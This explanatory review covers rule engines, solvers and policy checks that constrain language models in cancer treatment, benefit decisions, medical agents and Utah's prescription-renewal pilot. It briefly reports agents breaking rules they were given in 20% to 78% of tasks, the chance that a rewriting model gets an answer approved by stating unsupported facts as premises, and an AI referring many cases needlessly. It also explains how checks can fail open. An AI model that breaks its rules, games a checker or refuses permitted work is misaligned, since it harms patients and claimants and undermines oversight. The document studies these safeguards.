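*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to divide the work between a model and code for cancer treatment guidelines. Its system, MedDEx, dates from October 2026. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 drafted its rules as code from published guidelines, and the researchers corrected the code by comparing it with the guidelines, running example cases and reading it themselves. No independent clinician validated the code.

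For lung cancer, a language model extracts facts from the patient's record, such as the size of the tumour and which lymph nodes contain cancer. Code then works out the stage, which has a category for the tumour (T), the lymph nodes (N) and distant spread (M). The code uses the stage and other facts to choose one of nine treatment scenarios, such as "after surgery" or "advanced cancer, first treatment". Finally, the model writes a treatment plan using the guideline for that scenario.

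One patient had already had a 1.8 cm tumour removed, and one of two nearby lymph nodes contained cancer. The tumour also had a mutation in the EGFR gene, which certain drugs target. The code calculated the stage as T1bN1M0 and selected the scenario for patients who have had surgery. The model then recommended the drug osimertinib for at least three years, as the patient's own doctor had. A competing system recommended the same drug but missed the affected lymph node, so it got the stage wrong.

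To see which parts mattered, the researchers changed one at a time and measured how closely the plans agreed with those of the treating doctors, on a scale of 0 to 100. These results are for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, reading 1,000 records in English:

| Version | Agreement when given the correct stage | Agreement when working from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 65.5 | 57.6 |
| Model chooses the scenario | 60.8 | 54.4 |
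| Model works out the stage | 65.5 | 56.3 |
| Model sees all nine guidelines | 49.8 | 44.9 |

Working out the cancer stage in code instead of with the model raised the share of exactly correct stages from 8% to 27%, but the plans improved by only about one point. This is probably because the choice of scenario depends on broad differences, such as whether the cancer has spread to distant organs. Confusing two sizes of small tumour makes the stage wrong but usually leads to the same guideline.

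Showing the model only the relevant guideline made by far the largest difference. Recording the patient's facts in fixed fields instead of a free-text summary also helped considerably, adding nine points on average, compared with two for working out the stage in code. The rules for choosing a scenario were of little use without the right facts. When the researchers kept those rules but fed them a free-text summary and the model's own guess at the stage, the system chose the same scenario as the doctor in 25% of cases, down from 67%.

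Even with better prompts, the model matched the doctor's choice of scenario less often than the code did. Given the same facts and the correct stage, the code matched it in 80% of cases. The model matched it in 38% when it saw only the list of scenarios and 60% when it also saw the guideline's rules for choosing between them. Asking the model to reason step by step gave 58%, and adding nine worked examples lowered this to 35%. Most of the remaining errors were mix-ups between related scenarios. With step-by-step reasoning, the model picked the right broad group as often as the code did.

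The advantage of code also varied between tests. On one benchmark, where the system had to follow a guideline's decision tree and state its conclusion, MedDEx with Qwen3-8B scored 96%, and the best method that left the decision to the model scored 84%. The code came from the same decision trees that defined the right answers, so this test was partly circular, like the spacecraft test. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the scores were nearly equal, at 69.7% and 69.4%, because the guideline often left several options open and the model still had to choose.

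All three models that Lu and colleagues tested have only seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than current frontier models. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 wrote the rules but weren't tested on the cases, so the study doesn't show whether they would need the rules. Because MedDEx fills some missing values with defaults, it offers no evidence about a system that stops when a fact is unknown.

### Checking the stated reason for a benefit decision

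Encoded rules can also be used to check decisions made by someone else. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a system that does this for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. OpenAI's o1 translated the state's eligibility rules into logic and attached the source clause to each rule. The system then translates the reason given in a letter refusing or ending someone's benefits into the same logic, and uses a solver to check whether the reason, the facts and the decision are consistent with the law.

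In one real case, San Diego County ended a man's benefits because his income was too high for a household of one. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41. Under the encoded rule, a household is not eligible if its income exceeds the limit, for which the researchers used $2,082. The solver found no conflict in the county's decision. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" and kept the same explanation, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the clause on income limits, §63-409.111.

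The test used 50 cases from the state's appeal records, each with its original outcome and again with the outcome reversed. The solver classified about 98% of the 100 versions correctly. It was less precise about which clauses were involved, with scores ranging from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship, where 1 is perfect.

Reversing the outcome creates an obvious error, though. A letter that says "your income is too high, so you are eligible" contradicts itself, and the solver could detect that even if o1 had encoded the statute badly. Real mistakes are usually subtler, such as applying the wrong income limit, and the test contained none of that kind. The hearing record for the San Diego case gives two limits, $1,354 for most one-person households and $2,082 for those in a special category. This man was over both, but for someone with an income of $1,700 the decision would depend on which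 limit applied.

Consistency is also a fairly low standard. If a county refused someone for a reason the law doesn't recognise, that reason might not contradict any of the encoded rules. The solver would then accept it, unless the encoding also excluded any grounds for refusal it didn't list. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla say that their system evaluates the explanation, not whether the person was eligible.

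### Code or a capable model alone

Accuracy is no longer a strong reason to prefer code when the rule is short and the facts are clearly stated. By April 2026, three frontier models were getting all 74 insurance scenarios right. Code probably still has an advantage when a decision takes many steps or draws on a large body of rules, but the evidence for this comes mainly from small models and from larger ones using little or no extended reasoning. Nobody has yet fairly tested the latest models, using extended reasoning, on rules that independent experts have checked.

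The accuracy of model-drafted rules is a bigger unknown. None of these projects measured how often a drafted rule differs from the law, as judged by an outside lawyer or doctor. A drafting error can also do more damage than a single wrong answer. If an agency incorrectly encodes an exemption that 2% of claimants rely on, the engine may refuse all of them until someone notices. But the agency can then fix the rule once and rerun old files to find everyone affected, whereas it can't correct a commercial model in the same way.

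The clearest advantage of code is its stability, which a model that reads the files doesn't share. Simpson and colleagues write that no language model takes part in a decision once the rules are compiled, yet Sonnet 4.6 read every case in their LegalBench test. An agency with a similar set-up would have to retest the reading step regularly, though that is a narrower task than retesting a model that also decides the case.

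Cost is a fairly minor reason to have code apply the rules. Simpson and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 cost about two cents and took two to five seconds per scenario, while the engine cost almost nothing and took less than a millisecond. At that price, using a model to decide a million claims would cost about $20,000, which is trivial next to the cost of the officials who handle them. Most agencies would have to pay for a model to read the files anyway. Specialists' time to check the rules and write the test cases is a larger expense, which makes sense for a rule applied to thousands of claims a year but perhaps not for one applied to ten. Code does save a lot compared with systems in which several copies of a model discuss each case. On the multiple-choice medical test, one such system needed about 21 model calls per case and MedDEx needed two, with almost identical accuracy. But a single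 call with a plain prompt came within a point of both in accuracy.

Both approaches need upkeep. The income limits in the San Diego case applied only from October 2019 to September 2020, and an engine that kept using them would have been wrong from October 1, 2020. With a model alone, the agency could replace the old text with the new, but it would need to test the model again whenever the law or the model changed. With an engine, it has to revise the encoding and rerun its test cases, including those that earlier versions passed. Regenerating all the rules with a newer model is riskier than editing only the affected ones. A changed drafting model might produce wrong rules that happen to pass the tests, which Simpson and colleagues list as an open problem.

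Code also makes a decision easier to audit, because the engine's record of which condition failed is more reliable than a model's account of its own reasons. This may matter more than a few points of accuracy to a lender explaining a refusal or a claimant preparing an appeal. The record still needs to include the passage where the model found each fact and a citation for the rule. A person needs to have checked that citation, because a model also linked the rule to its clause.

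## Checking an answer against fixed rules before it is released

Software can run a fixed check on a model's answer before anyone receives it. This design is less demanding than a rule engine, which decides the case itself and so needs someone to encode the whole rule first. Depending on the result of the check, the software releases the answer, blocks it, sends it back for rewriting or asks a clarifying question. The check can only find errors that its rules describe, and it usually needs a model to translate the answer into terms those rules can test.

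### Overriding the model's verdict

In the simplest version, code replaces the model's answer whenever a listed condition holds. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides* gives a working example that moderates user-submitted text. A model labels each message "safe", "review" or "block". Code then searches the message for contact details and banned words, and changes the label to "block" if it finds any. In one example, the model labels a message "safe" although it contains an email address, so the code blocks the message and keeps a record of the model's original reasoning.

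An unemployment agency could use the same design to replace "not eligible" with "inconclusive" whenever the file has no entry for the severity of the misconduct. This would be a hard rule because nothing the model writes could override it.

If no listed condition holds, however, the model's verdict stands even if it is wrong. For example, if the file records the severity, the worker's intent and the employer's policy, but the model misapplies an exception, the override would not correct the error. Temporal's rules can also only add blocks, so a harmless message that the model wrongly blocks stays blocked. Code can find an email address by its format, but deliberate misconduct has no recognisable format, so a model would have to extract that fact first, and its mistakes would carry over to the override.

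When a fixed rule overrides the model's answer, the rule becomes the reason for the decision. A US lender would have to base its explanation to the applicant on that rule, not on the model's reasoning for the answer it replaced.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Automated Reasoning checks, a service from Amazon's cloud business AWS, test the content of an answer against a whole policy. Amazon's researchers first described the method in November 2025 in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025). A later version, by An, Bayless and colleagues, illustrates the method with a park's admission rules.

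Regular admission costs $50, and the low-season price is 75% of that, or $37.50. People over 65 get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can also buy credits in batches of five, at 60 cents for each dollar of credit, and use them for up to half the admission fee. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. Visitors pay a 10% tax on whatever they spend. A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether she can visit in the low season, and it answers that she can't.

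Before any questions arrive, a language model translates the policy into logical rules and a list of variables, which experts can review and correct. To check the chatbot's reply, three language models separately translate the conversation into premises and a claim. Here the premises are that she is a senior, it is low season and she has $35.40, and the claim is that she can't enter. A solver then compares the premises and claim with the rules.

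Without credits, she would pay $(0.6 \times 37.50 + 10) \times 1.1 = \$35.75$, which is too much. With credits, her discount shrinks and the fee rises to $38.125, but she can cover $15 of it with credits that cost her $9. Her total is then $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax, which she can afford. The solver therefore reports that the chatbot's claim holds in one scenario and fails in another. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, both since replaced, had marked the chatbot's answer correct.

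Let $M$ be the policy, $P$ the premises and $C$ the claim, and let $X \models Y$ mean that $Y$ must be true whenever $X$ is. The service can return seven findings, listed here with the response recommended in AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*:

| Finding | When it applies | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | $M \land P \models C$ | Send the answer |
| Invalid | $M \land P \models \neg C$ | Rewrite the answer, and block it if that fails |
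| Satisfiable | Neither $C$ nor $\neg C$ follows | Add the missing conditions, or ask the user |
| Impossible | $M \models \neg P$ | Ask the user to clarify, and review the policy if the problem persists |
| Translation ambiguous | The translations disagree | Ask the user what they meant |
| Too complex | The text exceeds processing limits | Simplify it, or say that the answer could not be verified |
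| No translations | Nothing in the text matches the policy's variables | Send the answer unchecked, or use other filters |

An "impossible" result can reveal a mistake in the encoded policy. An airline's refund policy denied refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but elsewhere made an exception for people denied boarding. The automatic translation encoded both rules but didn't make the second an exception to the first. When a test question described a passenger who had been denied boarding, the two rules contradicted each other and the service returned "impossible".

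The finding "satisfiable" indicates a missing premise, as in an undeterminable case. If a file records only "fired for misconduct" and the model answers "not eligible", a correctly encoded policy should give this finding, with one scenario in which the worker qualifies and one in which she doesn't. AWS suggests giving both scenarios to a language model and having it write one to three questions. This is a less exact way to choose a question than testing each missing fact in code, because the two scenarios may differ in several ways that don't matter.

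AWS also suggests adding the missing conditions, but this works better for a chatbot that explains a policy than for a system that decides cases. "You are not eligible if you acted deliberately" could be a valid statement, but the agency still wouldn't know whether she acted deliberately.

The check also doesn't establish that the premises are true. An and colleagues give the example "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park", which the service splits into a premise about the money and a claim about entry. "Since you acted deliberately, you are not eligible" could pass in the same way, even if the file contains nothing about intent. The service ignores text the application marks as source material, so it won't compare the premise with the file. Rewriting could make this problem worse if the model gets its answer approved by stating an assumed fact as a premise. The finding lists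 the premises, so the application can compare them with the recorded facts and reject any that the file doesn't support.

AWS calls the service "detect" only, meaning it reports findings but never blocks anything itself. The customer's application has to determine what happens after each finding. If it logs an "invalid" finding but sends the letter anyway, the check is not working as a hard rule. The application also has to check more than the finding's label, because a "valid" finding covers only the parts of the answer that the service could translate and lists the rest separately.

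### What the 99% figure measures

Amazon's paper reports more than 99% soundness, which sounds like the share of approved answers that are correct. It is actually one minus the number of wrong approvals divided by all decisions, including the many decisions in which the service approved nothing:

$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{\text{wrong approvals}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

The researchers started with ConditionalQA, a public set of questions about policy documents with human-written answers. They created wrong answers by removing a condition, reversing a yes or no, or merging contradictory answers. The resulting set had 377 correct answers and 186 others, and they checked each one three times, for 1,689 decisions. The policies had been translated automatically, and nobody had corrected the translations.

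The service approved 179 answers, of which 10 (5.6%) were wrong. Its soundness was still 99.4%, or $1 - 10/1{,}689$, because soundness is calculated over all answers, not just the approved ones. It failed to validate 962 of the 1,131 correct answers (85%). Approving nothing would have scored 100% for soundness, and approving everything would have scored 67%.

An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, but they chose it because their customers want to know how likely a request is to receive a wrong approval. A claimant who has received an approved answer would care more about the 5.6%. That figure is uncertain because the ten errors could come from as few as four questions.

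The researchers also had language models judge the same answers without a solver:

| Check | Soundness | Correct answers approved | Approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations must agree | 99.4% | 15% | 5.6% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 98.4% | 28% | 7.8% |
| Three model judges, all must agree | 98.2% | 32% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 97.1% | 55% | 7.3% |

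Much of the service's lead in soundness comes from approving fewer answers. If Sonnet had approved only 179 answers at the same error rate, it would have made about 13 mistakes and scored 99.2%. The solver's clearer advantage is that it identifies the rules behind each verdict, so a reviewer can check them.

In the airline example, several hours of correcting the refund policy by hand raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and eliminated both wrong approvals. But the test had only 62 cases, and the team had held out just a third of them from the correction process.

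An and colleagues argue that an unapproved answer isn't a failure, because the system can revise it or pass it to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that the service approved from 9% to 46%. Most of the gain came from "satisfiable" answers. On the ConditionalQA set, ten rounds raised the share only from 10.5% to 23.6%. It includes 14 questions that can't be answered from the source documents, and after revision the service approved an answer to one of them. When a panel of model judges provided the feedback instead, answers to nine were approved. The service was therefore much better than the panel at rejecting unsupported answers, but an agency would still need staff to handle the many correct answers it doesn't approve.

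### Policies that block an agent's actions

Some models, called "agents", also take actions, such as ordering a drug through a hospital's records system. A check can run on each proposed action before it takes effect. This is often easier than checking prose because the action already has structured fields.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined how many written rules code could enforce in this way. Their medical example was MedAgentBench, a test in which agents read and update patient records. It had no safety policy, so the team used language models and an automated hazard analysis to generate one with 88 rules. They excluded 31 as outside the agent's control, infeasible or not really rules, and judged that code could enforce 34 of the other 57 (60%). Across this policy and two others, for an airline agent and a car's voice assistant,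 the equivalent share was 74%, and nearly all of the enforceable rules needed only simple checks. Code couldn't enforce rules about tone, invented information or common sense, or most rules that prescribed a sequence of steps.

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) automated the translation of the medical policy into rules. Gemini 3 Pro drafted the rules in Cedar, Amazon's language for permissions. A conventional program checked the drafts for syntax errors, conflicts and rules that could never apply, and a second model compared them with the original text. Gemini then used the feedback from both to write another draft. One resulting rule blocks a prescription unless the user has confirmed that the patient's allergies have been reviewed.

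The paper concludes that these rules cover substantially more of the policy than the 23 it says Hong and colleagues coded by hand. But the researchers didn't count how many of the 88 rules the Cedar version covers. They replayed recorded test runs and counted those in which Cedar blocked an action. Cedar did so in 167 of the 300 runs that already had the hand-coded checks, which they take as evidence of broader coverage. They also say that Cedar's block rate was consistently higher than the violation rate Hong and colleagues had found. But the block rate was lower, at 30% against 39%, in runs where the agent used the benchmark's original tools.

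A block rate is a poor measure of coverage, because a single rule forbidding all changes would block every run that attempted one. On benign tasks, Cedar blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation. A live agent might have responded by asking for that confirmation, but a replay can't show whether it would have.

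Other blocks came from checks that Claude Opus 4.7 copied from the earlier team's software, which could conflict with the written policy. The policy, enforced by a Cedar rule, forbids marking an order as urgent unless the user asks for it. A copied rule rejects any service order with a stated priority other than "stat" (immediate). The two rules therefore block an order that the user hasn't called urgent whether the agent labels it routine or immediate, and it can pass only if the agent leaves the priority out.

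The appendix also shows that the Cedar version leaves out much of the policy. By its own description, the policy has 56 clauses in eight sections, but the rules labelled as coming from it cite only 17 of them. This isn't an exact measure of coverage, because one clause can contain several of the 88 rules. Four sections, including those on clinical reasoning and on refusing misuse, have no Cedar rules. The translation also omits the instruction not to assume missing details. Code can block a prescription with no dosing instructions, but it can't determine from the order alone whether the doctor specified the dose or the model made it up. To catch made-up doses, which an ask-first rule is meant to prevent, the system would need to record where each value came from.

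Hong and colleagues tested live agents. When the enforceable rules appeared only in the prompt, agents broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the test. Enforcing the rules in code eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed as many tasks as before or more. The researchers suggest that when an action is blocked with a clear reason, the agent can try something permitted instead.

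### Checks while the model is still reasoning

If an answer is checked only when it is finished, the model may already have done a lot of work based on an early mistake. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) tests a model's reasoning as it develops. Claude Opus 4.7 first turns a written policy into small checking programs that can each return true, false or unknown. While the main model works, the system extracts the facts those programs need, either directly from the main model's actions or by prompting a separate copy of it.

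The checks normally run in parallel with the main model, so they don't slow it down if it makes no mistakes. If a check returns false, the system discards the reasoning written since the point being checked and resumes with an explanation of the error. After five failed corrections, it outputs "No solution". Actions that change a record must wait for the check. For example, when a shop's agent tries to refund a cancelled order, the program compares the refund's destination with the original payment method before any money moves.

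On 114 telephone-company support tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark, Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model, scored 32% without checks and 42% with checks written from the policy. The score rose to 71% when the researchers added rules based on mistakes in a few recorded runs, and to 88% with further checks that used each request to determine which actions were needed. The written policy was incomplete. For instance, it allowed the agent to add up to two gigabytes of data, while the test required exactly two. The largest gains thus came from knowledge missing from the policy, some of it learned from the benchmark itself, and an agency would have to collect such knowledge from its own cases.

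Vague rules caused the opposite problem. In a separate safety test, the guidance warned against calling tools before obtaining the necessary information but did not define "necessary". The generated checks were too strict and blocked some tasks that the agent could have completed safely.

The system also accepts unknown results, because it intervenes only when a check returns false. If it can't find the original payment method, the refund can apparently go ahead. Accepting unknowns is reasonable early in a task, when many facts are still missing. But before a final decision or payment, a regulated system should treat "unknown" as a reason to stop, unless the missing fact can't change the outcome.

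### When the check itself fails

A check can also time out, crash or receive unreadable data. A system that then blocks the action "fails closed", and one that lets it through "fails open". Mondl and colleagues say their system fails closed if the policy engine has an error. But its first rule permits every action that no other rule forbids, so any action missed in the translation goes through.

In the same system, missing data affects the rules differently. If the record of the conversation is unavailable, the confirmation rule blocks all changes to patient records. But the rule for a search that matches several patients does nothing, so the agent could read the wrong person's file. Each rule needs its own instruction for missing data, even if the engine as a whole fails closed.

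Two of the three ways to call Amazon's service skip the check, without raising an error, when text lacks the right tags. The only sign is a usage count of zero. An application can avoid releasing unchecked decisions by requiring a "valid" finding first. AWS suggests that when repeated rewriting fails, an application can return its best attempt with a warning. That may be acceptable for a general enquiry, but someone who receives a refusal letter with a warning has still been refused.

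Failing closed has drawbacks too. A lender that holds back a decision must still meet Regulation B's 30-day limit, so a blocked case has to reach a person before the deadline. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may turn off a check that blocks too much.

The better choice also depends on what the action would do. If the check fails while an agency's software is about to stop someone's benefits, blocking the action keeps the payments going. If the software is about to approve a first payment, blocking it leaves the claimant without income until an official reviews the file. During an outage, the agency could let the software keep reading files, drafting letters and asking questions, and could move first-payment cases to the front of the officials' queue.

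## Testing the safeguards before and during use

Published failure rates apply to the rules, models and files that were tested, so an institution has to test its own system. Suppose a heart clinic plans to use a tool to calculate the CHADS2 stroke score. A language model reads each patient's notes, and the bounds algorithm chooses the questions for the doctor.

### Building the cases

The clinic can start with a complete case and remove one fact at a time. For example, a 78-year-old woman with high blood pressure and no heart failure, diabetes or earlier stroke has two points, just enough for high risk.

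| Fact removed | Possible totals | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | High risk |
| Age | 1 to 2 | Ask |
| High blood pressure | 1 to 2 | Ask |
| Heart failure | 2 to 3 | High risk |
| Diabetes | 2 to 3 | High risk |
| Stroke | 2 to 4 | High risk |

If the tool gets a case right when it has all the facts but wrong when one is missing, the missing fact is the likely reason. Watanabe and colleagues built their clinical test in much the same way, with about six cases for each scoring system.

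The test set also needs some cases with several facts missing, because removing one fact at a time won't cover every situation in which the tool should ask. A man of 60 with none of the risk factors has zero points. If only his diabetes status or only his heart failure status is missing, his total is at most one. If both are missing, his total could reach two and the tool should ask.

The clinic also has to remove indirect clues, because a note that omits diabetes but lists metformin, a diabetes drug, still reveals the diagnosis. For the synthetic emergency notes, Vera Zúñiga told the model writing them to leave out such clues and had a second model compare each note with the intended facts. Of the 1,200 notes, 22 needed another attempt.

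Code can label each case as determinable or not, but if the clinic uses the tool's own code for this, any bug in that code will also affect the answer key, so someone should work out a sample of cases by hand.

### What to measure

The clinic needs at least four separate results:

- The premature decision rate is the share of undeterminable cases in which the tool gives a category anyway. A lucky guess still counts.
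- The over-deferral rate is the share of complete and determinable cases in which the tool withholds a category or asks for more.
- The irrelevant question rate is the share of all questions whose answers couldn't have changed the category. A tool can be right to wait and still ask the wrong thing.
- Wrong categories need separate counts for each direction, because missing a needed blood thinner and taking an unneeded one carry different risks.

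An overall accuracy figure can hide all of this. In this invented example, two tools each read 1,000 notes, of which 900 settle the category and 100 don't:

| Result | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Needless deferrals on settled notes | 45 | 0 |
| High-risk patients placed too low on settled notes | 0 | 5 |
| "High risk" given too early | 5 | 0 |
| "Not high risk" given too early | 0 | 45 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 95% |
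| Over-deferral rate | 5% | 0% |
| Premature decision rate | 5% | 45% |

Tool A's errors mostly waste doctors' time. Tool B reassures nearly half of the patients whose risk is still unknown. Tool B's accuracy looks good only because few notes in this test leave the risk unknown. If half did and the error rates stayed the same, Tool A would still score 95%, but Tool B would fall to about 77%.

The same thing happened in the emergency study when Vera Zúñiga varied how many facts were missing. With 10% missing, about a quarter of cases were undetermined, and treating missing findings as normal gave the right category 96% of the time. With 50% missing, 82% of cases were undetermined and accuracy fell to 82%. A vendor could therefore quote 96% or 82% accuracy for the same policy, depending on how many facts were missing in the test.

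### Testing the code

Code that applies a rule needs to be tested separately from the model that reads the notes, because such code can easily contain errors. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) audited all 55 calculators behind MedCalc-Bench and reported more than 20 errors, although the benchmark had appeared at a leading conference.

Boundary tests use values at and on either side of each cut-off. For CHADS2, that means patients aged 74, 75 and 76, and total scores of one, two and three. One MedCalc-Bench calculator for gut bleeding gave four points instead of six when blood urea was exactly 70, an error that tests on thousands of ordinary patients might miss.

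A property-based test generates many random patients and checks a statement that should hold for all of them, such as "adding a risk factor never lowers the total", so nobody has to work out the right answer for each case. Vera Zúñiga used such tests to check that every way of filling in the missing facts gave a score within the calculated bounds, and that facts labelled irrelevant never changed the category. A property test could also have caught one of MedCalc-Bench's worst bugs, a misspelt variable name ("liver_diease") that gave patients with liver disease no points for it. A test that added liver disease to random patients and checked that the total rose would have failed. But the same kind of test for diabetes would pass even if a programmer gave it two CHADS2 points instead of one, because the total would still rise.

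Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. The clinic deliberately breaks a rule, reruns the tests and sees whether any of them fail. If it cuts the points for a stroke from two to one, a patient with a stroke and diabetes still has two points and stays at high risk. A test that checks only the risk category will catch the change only if its patient has a stroke and no other risk factor. For an ask-first rule, the most important mutation is making the code treat "unknown" as "no". If every test still passes, the clinic hasn't tested its safeguard. Some mutations are harmless, such as changing "two or more" to "more than one", which means the same for whole numbers.

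None of these methods catches a rule that the programmer misunderstood, because the programmer's expected answers will contain the same misunderstanding. So people who didn't encode the rule should write some of the test cases from the rule's original text. When Vera Zúñiga ran the study's code on facts recorded in MedCalc-Bench's training cases, it reproduced every answer for four calculators but only 51% of those for kidney function. The benchmark chose between actual, ideal and adjusted body weight, but Vera Zúñiga's version did not. Neither approach is simply a bug, but a hospital would need to know which one it was using before it set a drug dose.

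### What zero failures can show

Suppose the tool makes no premature decisions in $n$ independent test cases. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test hasn't ruled out at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,200 cases, the limit is 0.25%, or one failure in 400. To bring the limit below 0.1%, the clinic would need about 3,000 cases without a failure.

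The right $n$ is often smaller than the total number of test cases. Only undeterminable cases can produce a premature decision, and in the emergency study these were 600 of the 1,200 cases, so zero failures would give a limit of 0.5%. Each of the six calculators had only 100 such cases, so the limit for any one of them would be 3%. Matched cases also aren't independent, so six versions of 200 patients may provide little more evidence than 200 cases, which would give a limit of about 1.5%.

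A clinic should also compare each decision with the original note, because a failure rate based on extracted facts can miss extraction mistakes. The bounds algorithm's reported rate of premature decisions was zero, even though the model reading the notes sometimes recorded an unmentioned finding as absent. When such a mistake settled the category, the system decided before anyone had supplied the fact. The zero rate was therefore apparently measured against the extracted facts rather than the notes.

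The bound says nothing about notes unlike those in the test, later versions of the model or errors in the answer key.

### Errors in the answer key

Older language models helped produce the answer key for MedCalc-Bench. GPT-3.5 matched patient notes to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the facts, and scripts calculated the answers. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate the 1,047 test answers without seeing the originals. They generally accepted an answer only if at least four copies agreed. They concluded that at least 27% of the original answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the note.

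Three physicians then worked through 50 cases, mostly without seeing either answer. They agreed with the new answer in 37 and the original in 10. The team chose these cases for their large disagreements, so the figures don't describe the whole benchmark.

Four frontier models tested in February 2026 scored 63% to 69% against the faulty original answer key, 16 to 23 points lower than against the corrected one. The 66 questions that the corrected key marks as unanswerable matter most for an ask-first rule, because the original key lists answers to them and so penalises a model for correctly withholding one. Developers who train on such a key would reward premature decisions.

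The corrections need checking too. All five copies of Gemini could make the same reading error, and only one physician reviewed each disputed case. The study also counted most whole-number scores as agreeing if they were within one point, which is too loose for a rule with a threshold. A CHADS2 total of one would count as agreeing with a total of two, although only two means high risk.

One of Krohn-Grimberghe's corrections also looks doubtful. It raises the blood urea nitrogen cut-off in the pneumonia score CURB-65 from above 19 to above 20 mg/dL. The original rule uses urea above 7 mmol/L, which converts to about 19.6 mg/dL of blood urea nitrogen, so a reading of 20 should earn the point. The old code therefore seems right for whole numbers. Krohn-Grimberghe worked alone with help from several language models.

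For a system in which a model extracts the facts and code calculates the answer, the audit's most useful advice is to score the extracted facts and the final answer separately. GLM-4.6V's score rose from 52% to 82% when the prompt included the calculator's formula, so much of what the benchmark had measured was recall of formulas. A clinic that has put the formula in code mainly needs to know whether the model extracts the right facts from the notes.

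### Simulated respondents

Studies that test clarifying questions usually use a program to answer them. This costs little and lets every system face the same simulated person. But even the noisy simulated clinician in the emergency study made errors at fixed rates, regardless of how the question was worded. A real doctor might misunderstand an ambiguous question every time, or correct an earlier answer when asked again. Benefit claimants may also guess which answer will get them paid.

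Simulations are therefore better for comparing ways of choosing questions than for predicting error rates in use. Before release, the clinic could have doctors answer the tool's questions from real files and check whether the doctors understood the questions.

### Running alongside people

Next, the clinic runs the tool in parallel with human decisions. The doctors score patients as usual without seeing the tool's answers, and the clinic later compares their scores with the tool's. Hiding the answers matters because a doctor who has just read "not high risk" may be less likely to look for a forgotten stroke.

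A disagreement between the tool and a doctor doesn't show which was wrong, so another doctor should review it. That doctor should also review a sample of the agreements, because the tool and the first doctor may have made the same mistake. The clinic also needs to know how often two doctors agree. If they agree on 92% of notes, a tool that agrees with them on 91% may be doing about as well as a colleague.

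Approval based on these tests covers only the versions tested. Providers sometimes change a model without announcing it, so the clinic should rerun a fixed set of cases on a schedule as well as after every known update. The set has to be large enough to reveal a change. If an update causes premature decisions in 2% of undeterminable cases, a set of 50 such cases has a 64% chance of showing at least one, while a set of 300 would almost certainly show one. The clinic should also withhold some cases from the people who adjust the prompts, who might otherwise tailor the prompts to the test cases.

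### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

In a staged release, the tool's decisions affect real cases, but people check all of them at first and fewer as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with Doctronic's AI system, which renews prescriptions. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to renew prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

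The eligibility rules are mostly fixed conditions. Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) reports that patients must confirm they are in Utah, choose a pharmacy there, and upload identification and a selfie. The drug must be on a list of 192 that includes no controlled substances. The system also checks a pharmacy database for an earlier prescription. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a drug or change the treatment.

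The screening is less exact than the drug list, which code can enforce, because recognising a clinically complex case takes judgement. The Utah Department of Commerce's letter to the state's medical board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), says that the AI must check for new side effects, drug interactions and allergies, and ask whether the drug is still working. It must pass the case to a physician if the information conflicts or the case is clinically complex.

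Healthesystems describes three phases in the contract. Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the fact, and then check 5% to 10% each month. But Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* puts the first threshold at 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs average only about 1.3 per drug. Even if 250 independent cases included no harmful errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the harmful error rate would be 1.2%.

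The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

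These figures roughly correspond to the two main error rates. The first reviewer judged that about 6% of all requests would have ended in a premature renewal and that about 9% were referred unnecessarily. The state's AI office said that overcaution was "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

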